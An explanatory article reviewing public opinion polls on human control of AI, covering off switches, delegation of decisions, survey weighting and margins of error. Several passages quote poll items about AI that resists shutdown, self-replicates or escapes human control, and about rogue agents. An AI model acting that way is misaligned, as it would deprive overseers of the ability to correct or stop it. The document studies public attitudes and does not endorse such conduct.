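# What the Public Thinks About Human Control of AI

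## What does it mean for humans to stay in charge of AI, and how is the public asked about it?

Public opinion on human control of artificial intelligence (AI) covers how far people think humans should direct AI systems and which decisions they think humans should keep for themselves. Researchers study it mostly through surveys, but also through experiments and by bringing citizens together to discuss the subject. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this young field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions, the oldest from 2014, and found a lack of good studies that track attitudes over time. Meanwhile, the share of US adults who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% by the summer of 2026, according to the Rutgers University survey report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want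 It in Charge*.

Human control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and to decide what to use them for. Hardly anyone opposes it when it is defined this way, which is part of the reason it is hard to poll. The phrase covers very different arrangements, and a person can insist on one while caring little about another.

### A decision, a system, a society

A hospital might use AI to read scans. If a doctor checks each reading before the patient hears anything, a human controls each decision. The hospital could also delegate the task by leaving it to the AI. Or it could use human oversight, where the AI reads the scans while a person watches and can step in.

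In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), pollsters asked adults whether they would rely on an AI tool, a human or both to read medical scans if the AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination, while 14% chose the human alone and 3% the AI alone. Most people therefore wanted a human involved even when told to assume that the AI was more accurate. But the pollsters didn't ask whose judgment should prevail when the two disagree, so the result doesn't show that 81% want a human veto. The Rutgers researchers addressed this more directly by asking who should make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide without human supervision.

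Control of a system, by contrast, means that people can correct the AI or switch it off, whatever it is deciding. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a survey by a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, pollsters asked 1,004 likely US voters whether powerful systems "must have mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down". Sixty-nine percent agreed strongly and another 14% somewhat. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI regulation, reports 86% agreement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That question didn't specify a mechanism, so respondents could have had in mind a plug in a data centre, a company withdrawing access to its model, or government limits on who gets specialised chips, which are very different amounts of control.

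Human control can also mean that people, not AI, settle the large questions about society's direction. The same Future of Life Institute survey included the statement "Humanity must remain in control of AI", followed by a clause giving humans the choice of how and whether to delegate decisions. Sixty-seven percent agreed strongly, 16% agreed somewhat, and only 4% disagreed. With so little disagreement, the question doesn't distinguish people's views very well. The Heartland Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, asked a more concrete question with the pollster Rasmussen Reports. Of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41% supported a theoretical proposal to give advanced AI systems authority over the majority of public policy decisions. The two results don't contradict each other, since the second survey sampled only younger voters and asked a different question, but someone who had seen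 only the first would probably not have expected the second.

People can have one of these kinds of control without the others. A doctor may sign off every reading from a system that the hospital has no means of changing. A country could fit every AI with a working off switch and still drift into leaving its budgets and prison sentences to AI, because nobody ever finds a good time to use the switch. Or voters might decide, openly and after a long argument, to let AI run the power grid without a human approving each action, in which case they would still control the overall direction but not the individual decisions. So a person's support for off switches is weak evidence of whether they would mind an AI judging loan applications.

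### Wanting, expecting and supporting

A second confusion is between what people want, what they expect, and which laws they support. Someone may, without contradiction, want a doctor to check every scan, expect hospitals to drop the check to save money, and oppose a law requiring it because they dislike regulation in general. A headline like "Americans say humans must control AI" could be based on any of these three kinds of answer.

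Questions about expectations and questions about policy can get very different answers from the same sample. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, found that 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. At least 33% of adults therefore supported the standards without expecting AI to do them more harm than good, so fear of personal harm can't fully explain the demand for rules.

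People's expectations can also differ from their policy preferences. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans believed that developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, while nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Someone who saw only the first result might think the public was resigned to minimal safeguards, or even content with them.

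Questions about worry are harder to classify. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about a house fire and still think one unlikely, so this result doesn't show how many respondents expect such a threat, or what policies they want. Dreksler and colleagues note more generally that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

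An early American survey on advanced AI already separated several of these answers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported on a survey of 2,000 US adults in June 2018, when few people had knowingly used an AI tool. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *High-level machine intelligence*. Thirty-one percent supported developing it, 27% opposed this, and 34% expected it to harm humanity on balance. Expected outcome and support correlated at 0.69, a strong correlation that still leaves many people whose expectations and policy views didn't match. These questions covered whether and when such machines would come and whether to build them, but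 not the override or the off switch, which are common topics in 2026 polls.

### From a sample to a country

Each of these percentages comes from a sample of people, in some polls little more than a thousand, meant to represent a whole population. How well they represent it depends first on how the pollster found them.

A probability panel is a standing group of survey respondents whom a research organisation recruited at random. One example is AmeriSpeak, run by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. NORC starts from a sampling list that covers about 97% of US households, draws households from it with a known chance of selection, and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and sometimes at the door. For each poll, it then draws a random subset of the panel's members. Many of the people selected don't take part. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), written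 for a July poll by the joint research centre of NORC and the Associated Press, the recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the members drawn for the poll completed it. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%. Quinnipiac instead gets its random sample by having live interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers.

An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys online. It is cheaper and faster to use than a random sample. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters this way in two days in June 2026. The Rutgers survey also used a non-random online sample, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region.

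Neither method produces a sample that mirrors the country, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of a sample. Each of them then counts 1.5 times, and each graduate about 0.67 times. In practice, pollsters weight by many traits at once. AP-NORC uses age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and the 2024 presidential vote. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey on opt-in panels, the weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36 around an average of 1, so the respondent with the largest weight counted about 18 times as much as the one with the smallest.

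The margin of error expresses how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The formula gives a margin of about ±2.1 percentage points for a sample of this size, while AP-NORC reports ±2.9.

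The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which a survey's design inflates the variance of its results compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect here is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.9/2.12)² ≈ 1.9. The 2,140 interviews therefore provide about as much information as 1,100 from a simple random sample.

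Most of that loss usually comes from unequal weights. When some people count several times as much as others, the result depends mostly on fewer people, and one unusual person with a large weight can shift it. If the weights average 1, the design effect from weighting is roughly 1 plus their variance. A sample in which half the people count 0.5 and half count 1.5 has a variance of 0.25 and a design effect of 1.25, so 1,000 interviews give roughly the precision of 800 equally weighted ones. AP-NORC's weights compensate for people who don't respond, households missing from the lists, and groups that the sample design over- or underrepresents. Sampling neighbours together can also increase the design effect, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

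The same calculation works for any poll that publishes its sample size and a margin of error that accounts for the survey's design. The last column below shows the reported margin divided by the simple margin, squared.

| Poll | Source of respondents | Respondents | Simple margin | Reported margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | probability panel | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.9 |
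| AP-NORC, July 2026 | probability panel | 1,165 | ±2.9 | ±3.7 | 1.7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | random telephone numbers | 1,397 | ±2.6 | ±3.3 | 1.6 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | opt-in web panels | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.8 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | web panels | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 | 2.3 |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one of the few polls to report a design effect, so readers don't have to calculate it. The figure is 1.68 for a probability panel of 1,330 adults.

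A margin of error is less meaningful, though, when the sample is made up of volunteers. Nobody knows what chance a given voter had of landing in the AI Policy Institute's sample. The ±4.2 margin is therefore right only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between the volunteers and everyone else. That is questionable for a survey about AI, since people who take surveys online plausibly spend more time with computers than others of the same age, schooling and politics. The Rutgers researchers also weighted by internet use, which should help. Probability panels have a milder version of the problem, because the 7.4% who respond may differ from those who don't.

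None of this would overturn a result like 86% against 6%, but it matters when opinion is close. In March, 45% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents supported the military's use of AI in surveillance and 44% opposed it, too close to tell which side was ahead with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. Margins are larger for subgroups. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was ±3.7 points for all adults but ±8.2 for independents. Margins of error also don't account for question wording, which moved support for federal oversight between 59% and 78% within a single AI Policy Institute survey.

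### Who pays for the question

News organisations commission many of these polls, among them CBS News (2026), which works with the firm YouGov, and Fox News (2026), and universities run others. Both have a reputation for accuracy to protect, although news organisations also need results that make headlines. Campaign groups and think tanks usually want results that support their existing arguments.

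Organizations that pay for polls seldom need to falsify anything to get the results they want, because they choose the subject and the wording and decide which results go in the press release. The Future of Life Institute survey, for example, asked voters to choose between two statements. One said that AI must stay under human control, and added that people should understand what a system is doing, that powerful AI needs a reliable off switch, and that its builders should be honest about what it can do. The other said that AI should run with more independence, because mandatory oversight slows progress. Voters preferred the first by 77% to 11%. But a voter who cared only about honest companies would have picked it too, so the 77% measures support for the whole package, and we can't tell how much of that is support for human control.

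Sponsors are quick to criticize each other's polling. Blue Rose Research (2026) wrote of a "public mandate" for government to protect Americans as AI spreads. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, called that report a messaging document for the Democratic Party and pointed to its last slide, about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". Three weeks earlier, ITIF had received the results of a poll it sponsored, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which concluded that the public "demands human control of AI". That conclusion was based on questions about the military, where 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, which is control of only one, rather special, kind of decision.

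In surveys of companies, "control" can have a different meaning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* cites the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 66% of business and IT leaders were at least moderately concerned about relying on foreign-controlled AI infrastructure. Those leaders were worried about who owns the infrastructure, and a poll of customers or employees might have found other concerns.

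The best way to check a sponsor's poll is to compare it with a similar question from a pollster with less at stake. When the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offered voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards. Three months later, Quinnipiac, which has no AI bill to promote, found 86% support for independent safety standards. The questions weren't identical, but the advocacy group's poll found less support than Quinnipiac's.

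## Do people want humans to stay in charge, and do they expect it?

Most Americans want humans to stay in charge of AI. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that adults rated protecting workers about as high as human control, and that most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These lower ratings make the high rating for control more meaningful, because they show that people didn't call every goal important. President Trump has resisted slowing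 down AI development because China might gain an advantage, but many more people rated control highly important than competing with China. The pollsters didn't ask anyone to choose between the two, though, and someone who rated control higher might still waver if told that China would build the same system six months later with no controls.

AP-NORC's question did not define control. The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey of likely voters was more specific. Besides a statement that humanity must remain in control, which 83% accepted, it included one calling for people to have the "authority and capacity" to understand AI systems, direct and restrict them, and override their decisions. Sixty-eight percent agreed strongly with this second statement, 17% agreed somewhat, and about 2% disagreed. A parliament can give people the authority to override an AI system, but they will have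 the capacity only if engineers can build systems that obey.

The format probably pushed these numbers up. Each statement appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", with no opposing view beside it, and some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreement still dropped to 76% for a rule against designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This is a bit odd, since an AI that resists shutdown is such a clear case of lost control. My best guess is that the ideas were unfamiliar, since the statement covered four things at once, some of which most voters have never had to think about, and 18% weren't sure.

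The same poll also made voters choose between opposing statements, which reduces the effect of people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Voters preferred the statement for human control by 77% to 11%. They also preferred the statements against monopolies (69% to 16%), for protecting human relationships (73% to 15%), for personal freedom and data rights (73% to 13%) and for holding AI builders responsible (72% to 15%), so control was the most popular of the five by only a few points. The pollsters then combined all five themes into one statement, beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 80% preferred it to a statement in favour of moving fast with few rules. That is three points more than human control received on its own, a difference within the margin of error. Many of these voters may simply favour restraining AI and the companies that build it,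 and choose whichever statement supports that.

In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, a majority of Americans said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This is different from wanting humans to stay in charge of AI. Someone may resent a search engine's AI answers because they can't turn them off, or resent an employer who screens applications with AI, yet have no opinion on whether humanity could shut down a powerful system.

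### Whether people think control will last

In 2023, 57.2% of Americans surveyed agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, but 47.9% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI.

Two years later, in late October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". A majority gave the opposite answer to the question about control.

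| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% | 47% |

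The other rows make it harder to believe that nearly two-thirds of Americans expect to lose control of AI, as the second row alone would suggest. Sixty-one percent called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% called it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least roughly a quarter of the sample must have called both likely. Those views can be consistent, since a system doesn't have to be smarter than people to escape their control. But it seems more likely that many respondents were willing to call any of these predictions likely, since each of the five got between 53% and 64%.

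Another result from the same survey supports this. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, but 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, which presumably few people would consider a mixed outcome. The question about effects let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 42% did. The prediction questions had no middle option, so people with no real view had to pick a side.

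Acquiescence could also explain part of the change since 2023. The AIMS statement was optimistic about control and the Yahoo/YouGov prediction was pessimistic, yet a majority agreed with each. Some people probably did become more pessimistic in between, but we can't tell how many from these two surveys. A more solid finding is that only 10% of Yahoo/YouGov respondents thought it "not likely at all" that AI would escape human control.

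Estimates of how many people expect the worst vary just as much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half the 53% that Yahoo/YouGov found for destruction seven months earlier. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, and extinction is a more specific outcome than destruction, but neither difference seems enough to halve the number. Concern hadn't clearly fallen in the meantime either, since 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll were concerned about a threat to human survival. The phrasing and the answer options probably account for much of the difference. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely weren't treating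 it as an emergency.

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity, and the repeated question makes the trend easier to interpret. In the spring of 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the figure at 43% that November. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. That drop is larger than sampling error would explain.

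AI systems improved a great deal over those twenty months, so concern wasn't just following what AI could do. News coverage may have mattered more. The first of these polls came within weeks of a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and by late 2024 that debate had faded from the headlines. Concern rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

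Like Quinnipiac's 73%, these figures measure concern rather than expectation. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that YouGov's wording conflates how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably answer "very concerned" because the outcome is so bad, or "not very concerned" because it is unlikely. Every round of the survey has this ambiguity, so it affects the trend less than the level of concern in any one round.

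In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Early users may have followed AI news closely, including the warnings. By 2025 most Americans had at least tried generative AI, and the pattern looked different in Gallup's *AI*, a survey report from that year. Seventy-one percent of daily users thought AI was just another technological advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup asked about a broader threat than extinction, so the two results don't clearly show that the pattern reversed.

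Among all adults, Gallup found that 49% thought AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use for their benefit, and 49% thought it was very different from earlier ones and "threatens to harm humans and society". Neither answer fit people who thought AI was very different but harmless.

Gallup also found that 59% of adults expected AI to reduce the need for humans to do important or creative tasks, while 38% thought it would mostly take over mundane tasks and free people for better work. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes on more work and decisions, without any sudden takeover. The 59% expect the first step of that process but not necessarily the rest, because people could stop doing important tasks themselves and still decide what AI does.

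### How far apart the wish and the expectation are

About 80% of Americans want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but only 37% think AI is unlikely to become too advanced to control, a gap of 43 percentage points. Using the more optimistic 2023 AIMS result instead narrows the gap to about 23 points. Neither gap is precise, because the polls sampled different people at different times, but both suggest that many more people want human control than expect it to last.

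Some of the 80% may have rated human control so highly partly because they fear losing it, since people seldom ask a government to prioritise something they think is not at risk. If so, a public more confident of keeping control would rate it lower even if it wanted control just as much.

Some people also want control but see no way to get it themselves. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story in Fortune on the September poll, brought up the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He expected AI to keep evolving regardless. Political parties could act on his behalf, but in the same poll, 39% of adults trusted neither major party to do a good job of handling AI.

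People's own habits show a smaller version of this gap. In Gallup's survey, 64% of adults planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, but only 41% never used generative AI. So at least 23% of adults planned to resist AI while already using it at least occasionally. Some of them may have had to use it at work, and others may not have thought of a chatbot as the kind of AI they meant to resist. Their intentions were a poor guide to their behavior, even though they had much more control over their own use of AI than over the future of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

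Pessimism doesn't seem to have made people give up on rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests they don't think the outcome is already settled.

### Rogue AI, or people with AI

Many people worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about losing control of the AI itself. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of adults said they were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which, if anything, should have raised the share who chose agents.

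An AI that follows every instruction and shuts down whenever its operator says so is under human control by the usual definition. But the operator could still use it to run scams or design a weapon, which is what the 52% said they worry about more. The off switch wouldn't prevent this, because the operator controls it. Addressing that fear would also require controlling the operator, for example by limiting who can use the most powerful systems or by punishing misuse.

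Quinnipiac asked which concern was greater, so the result doesn't show that the public dismisses rogue AI. A person could pick misuse while being nearly as worried about autonomous agents, and a third of adults put the agents first. Many were also worried about human survival, with 38% of adults very concerned that future AI systems could threaten it, 35% somewhat concerned, and 11% not concerned at all. But that question didn't say how the threat would arise, so the 73% can't all be counted as fearing a loss of human control. Someone who answered "very concerned" may have imagined a terrorist using AI to create a virus rather than an AI that refuses to be switched off.

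The same ambiguity could explain an apparent contradiction in the 2023 AIMS results. A majority of respondents agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, yet nearly half thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Both answers make sense if respondents were thinking of misuse, where humans keep control of AI and some of them use it to cause a catastrophe.

Job loss competes with both fears. When pollsters ask voters whether they worry more about AI disrupting the economy or escaping human control, voters lean towards the economy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. AP-NORC's respondents rated protecting workers and keeping control about equally important, but they could rate both highly, while these voters had to choose. Theusch talked about *Terminator*, but said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks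 running up and down the interstate day and night. Those trucks could put him out of work even if a human dispatcher could stop any of them.

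## Which decisions would people hand over to AI?

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI may still be glad to let it sort their email. A general question about control can't show which decisions they would hand over, so researchers name a particular decision and ask who should make it.

Many studies use some version of a four-step scale of how much of a decision is left to AI. For a bank loan, with a human alone, a loan officer decides without any AI. With a human assisted by AI, the AI recommends an answer and the officer decides. With AI under human oversight, the AI grants or refuses the loan, and the officer checks the result and steps in if it looks wrong. With AI alone, the AI decides and nobody checks the result.

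The two middle steps sound alike, and researchers sometimes merge them, but they lead to different results when a tired or busy officer does nothing. The loan is held up if the officer has to make the decision, while the AI's decision stands if the officer is only overseeing it.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, used this scale to survey 1,514 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and 45% of the second sample had tried it. Respondents first read a short explanation of AI that told them to think of current systems and their obvious successors, not machines from films. They then judged seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing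 whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

The table shows which arrangement respondents thought best, averaged over the seven decisions.

| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

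The main change was towards keeping AI out altogether. The share who found an AI decision "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. Baumann and colleagues describe this as a growing demand for human oversight, which is a little misleading. Support for letting AI decide under human oversight fell by four points, and people wanted more control than that arrangement gives them. In two-thirds of the answers in 2023, people still favoured some combination of human and AI.

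Preferences differed greatly between decisions, which the averages don't show. Only about 3% of respondents would have let AI end a therapy without human oversight. By 2023, about 40% wanted humans alone to make the most consequential decisions. People were more willing to involve AI in setting insurance premiums and granting loans, but demand for human control rose there too. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (human alone), the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

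Support for letting AI decide under human oversight rose from 17.67% to 20.12% for hiring, but fell for the other six decisions. The rise for hiring does not show that the Swiss had become more willing to let AI make these decisions, because a difference of about 2.5 points between two samples of this size could be due to chance alone, even before allowing for the weights. Support for hiring was also still below the average for the seven decisions.

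The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift. Swiss newspapers also wrote far more about AI in this period, including about its mistakes. A difference between language groups suggests that this coverage mattered. French and German speakers could use the same chatbots but mostly read different news. The share who wanted only humans to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers.

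### Using AI and being judged by it

By the summer of 2026, 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, but Rutgers researchers found that many still didn't want to be judged by one. They asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% of adults said that AI shouldn't be used at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, and 26% said the same for parole. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concluded that people are "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" as long as it doesn't make the final decision. That seems to overstate their comfort, since about half wanted AI to have no role.

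An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, from April 2025, asked whether people would be comfortable with AI doing four jobs.

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Screening health insurance claims | 23% | 71% |
| Screening loan applications | 27% | 67% |
| Screening job applications | 30% | 64% |
| Assisting police in identifying suspects | 53% | 42% |

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people object to AI influencing personal outcomes such as jobs and loans, but see policing as protecting society. That may be right, though an arrest is also a very personal outcome. Perhaps most respondents could picture themselves applying for a loan but not standing in a line-up. The wording of the questions could also explain the difference. The AI would "assist" the police but "screen" the applications, and a tool that screens applications may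 reject some before a human reads them. The police question therefore probably described less delegation on the four-step scale than the other three did.

People use AI for serious personal matters. In YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), 30% of Americans had used it for health advice and another 22% would consider it. Kyle Dropp, the president of Morning Consult, says in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) that Americans use AI for decisions about health, money and the law, although their trust in it lags behind their use.

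These views can be consistent, because people have more control over some uses of AI than others. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask a different chatbot or see a doctor. Someone whose insurer screens claims with AI didn't choose the system and can't ignore its decision. The first person fits the four-step scale as a human assisted by AI, but the scale doesn't cover the second, because the human who might check the decision works for the insurer.

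In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of adults said they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, while 15% were willing. The question mentioned only assigning tasks and schedules, where the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to fix, so many people may simply dislike taking orders from a machine.

### Would a more accurate AI change people's minds?

In a question about medical scans, Quinnipiac told people to assume that the AI was more accurate than a human, and 81% still wanted a human involved alongside it. This comes close to testing whether people resist handing decisions to AI because they think it makes too many mistakes. If that were the reason, they should accept AI decisions once it makes fewer mistakes than humans do. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI.

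But the 81% may have been thinking about accuracy too. Suppose an AI misses 5 tumours in 100, a radiologist misses 10, and their mistakes are independent. If the hospital follows up whenever either of them sees something, together they miss only one tumour in 200, but raise more false alarms. A patient who cared only about finding the tumour would choose the combination. However, if the radiologist makes the final decision and often overrules the AI when it is right, the pair could do worse than the AI alone.

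The 14% who wanted only a human are harder to explain this way. Either they knowingly gave up some accuracy to have a human read the scan, or they didn't believe AI would be more accurate. Disbelief is quite plausible, since 76% of adults in the same Quinnipiac University Poll said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. So the result counts against the idea that people would let AI take over diagnosis as soon as it outperformed doctors, but it doesn't show that they care about something other than a correct diagnosis.

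Comparing two medical decisions suggests that people care about more than accuracy. Only 14% wanted to keep AI out of reading scans, but in the Rutgers survey at least 45% wanted to keep it out of deciding who gets priority for a procedure. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a factual question, but choosing between a young parent and an older patient who has waited longer involves a moral judgement, and there may be no agreed right answer against which to measure an AI's accuracy. The comparison is rough because the Rutgers researchers, unlike those who asked about scans, didn't ask people to assume that the AI was better.

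YouGov found a similar difference within one sample of 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring of 2026. Forty-seven percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. In the same survey, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. The table shows the share who rated AI at least equal to the professionals.

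| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Choosing job candidates | 32% | 37% |
| Conducting therapy | 24% | 28% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

These ratings partly support the accuracy explanation. The tasks that people are most reluctant to hand over are also ones they think AI does badly, so an AI judge might be unpopular because people expect poor judgements from it. Oddly, they expect little improvement. Most of the figures rise by only a few points over a decade, even though AI had improved enormously in the preceding several years. People may underestimate the technology, or they may not think of judging a case as something a machine could get better at, because part of what they want from a judge is a human being who has listened to them.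 The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Stakes and second chances

People are generally less willing to hand a decision to AI when the stakes are higher. They resist AI more for releasing prisoners than for flagging fake news, and more for treating patients than for planning trips. But stakes can't fully explain these preferences, because the Swiss found AI more acceptable for diagnosis than for hiring, even though a missed diagnosis can kill someone and a rejected CV means a lost interview. The European Union's AI Act classifies both uses as high-risk.

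The study with the widest range of everyday tasks is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by themselves. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each judged nine tasks from a list of 45 covering nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, and mental health averaged 1.51. In nearly a third of the answers about mental health, people wanted the AI to do nothing.

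Respondents also rated their trust on a five-point scale. AI agents working alone scored 3.02, human workers 3.41, and teams of humans and AI 3.43. Adding AI to a human worker made almost no difference to trust, but AI working without a human scored about 0.4 points lower.

The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These participants knew AI unusually well. All of them had used it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it. Even so, they handed over an entire task in only 15% of their answers, and the general public would probably delegate less.

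Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. Each extra point of trust went with about a half-point stronger wish to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. It made no clear difference how much a task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about.

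The result shows that stakes added little once the researchers had accounted for people's trust in the AI and the area of life each task belonged to. That seems to contradict the idea that high stakes put people off, but it is hard to tell, because trust and area may already include some of the effect of stakes. If high stakes make people trust an AI less, and they delegate less as a result, this appears in the statistical model as an effect of trust. If mental health as a whole has higher stakes than travel, that difference appears as an effect of area.

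How easily a decision can be undone may matter too. One participant wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", the step that creates a commitment. Another was happy for an agent to work autonomously as long as they could review major changes. Both wanted to be involved at the point where mistakes become harder to undo. It is unclear how common this preference is. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto, but the question was about how the AI should do the task, so people who assumed they would have a veto had no particular reason to mention it.

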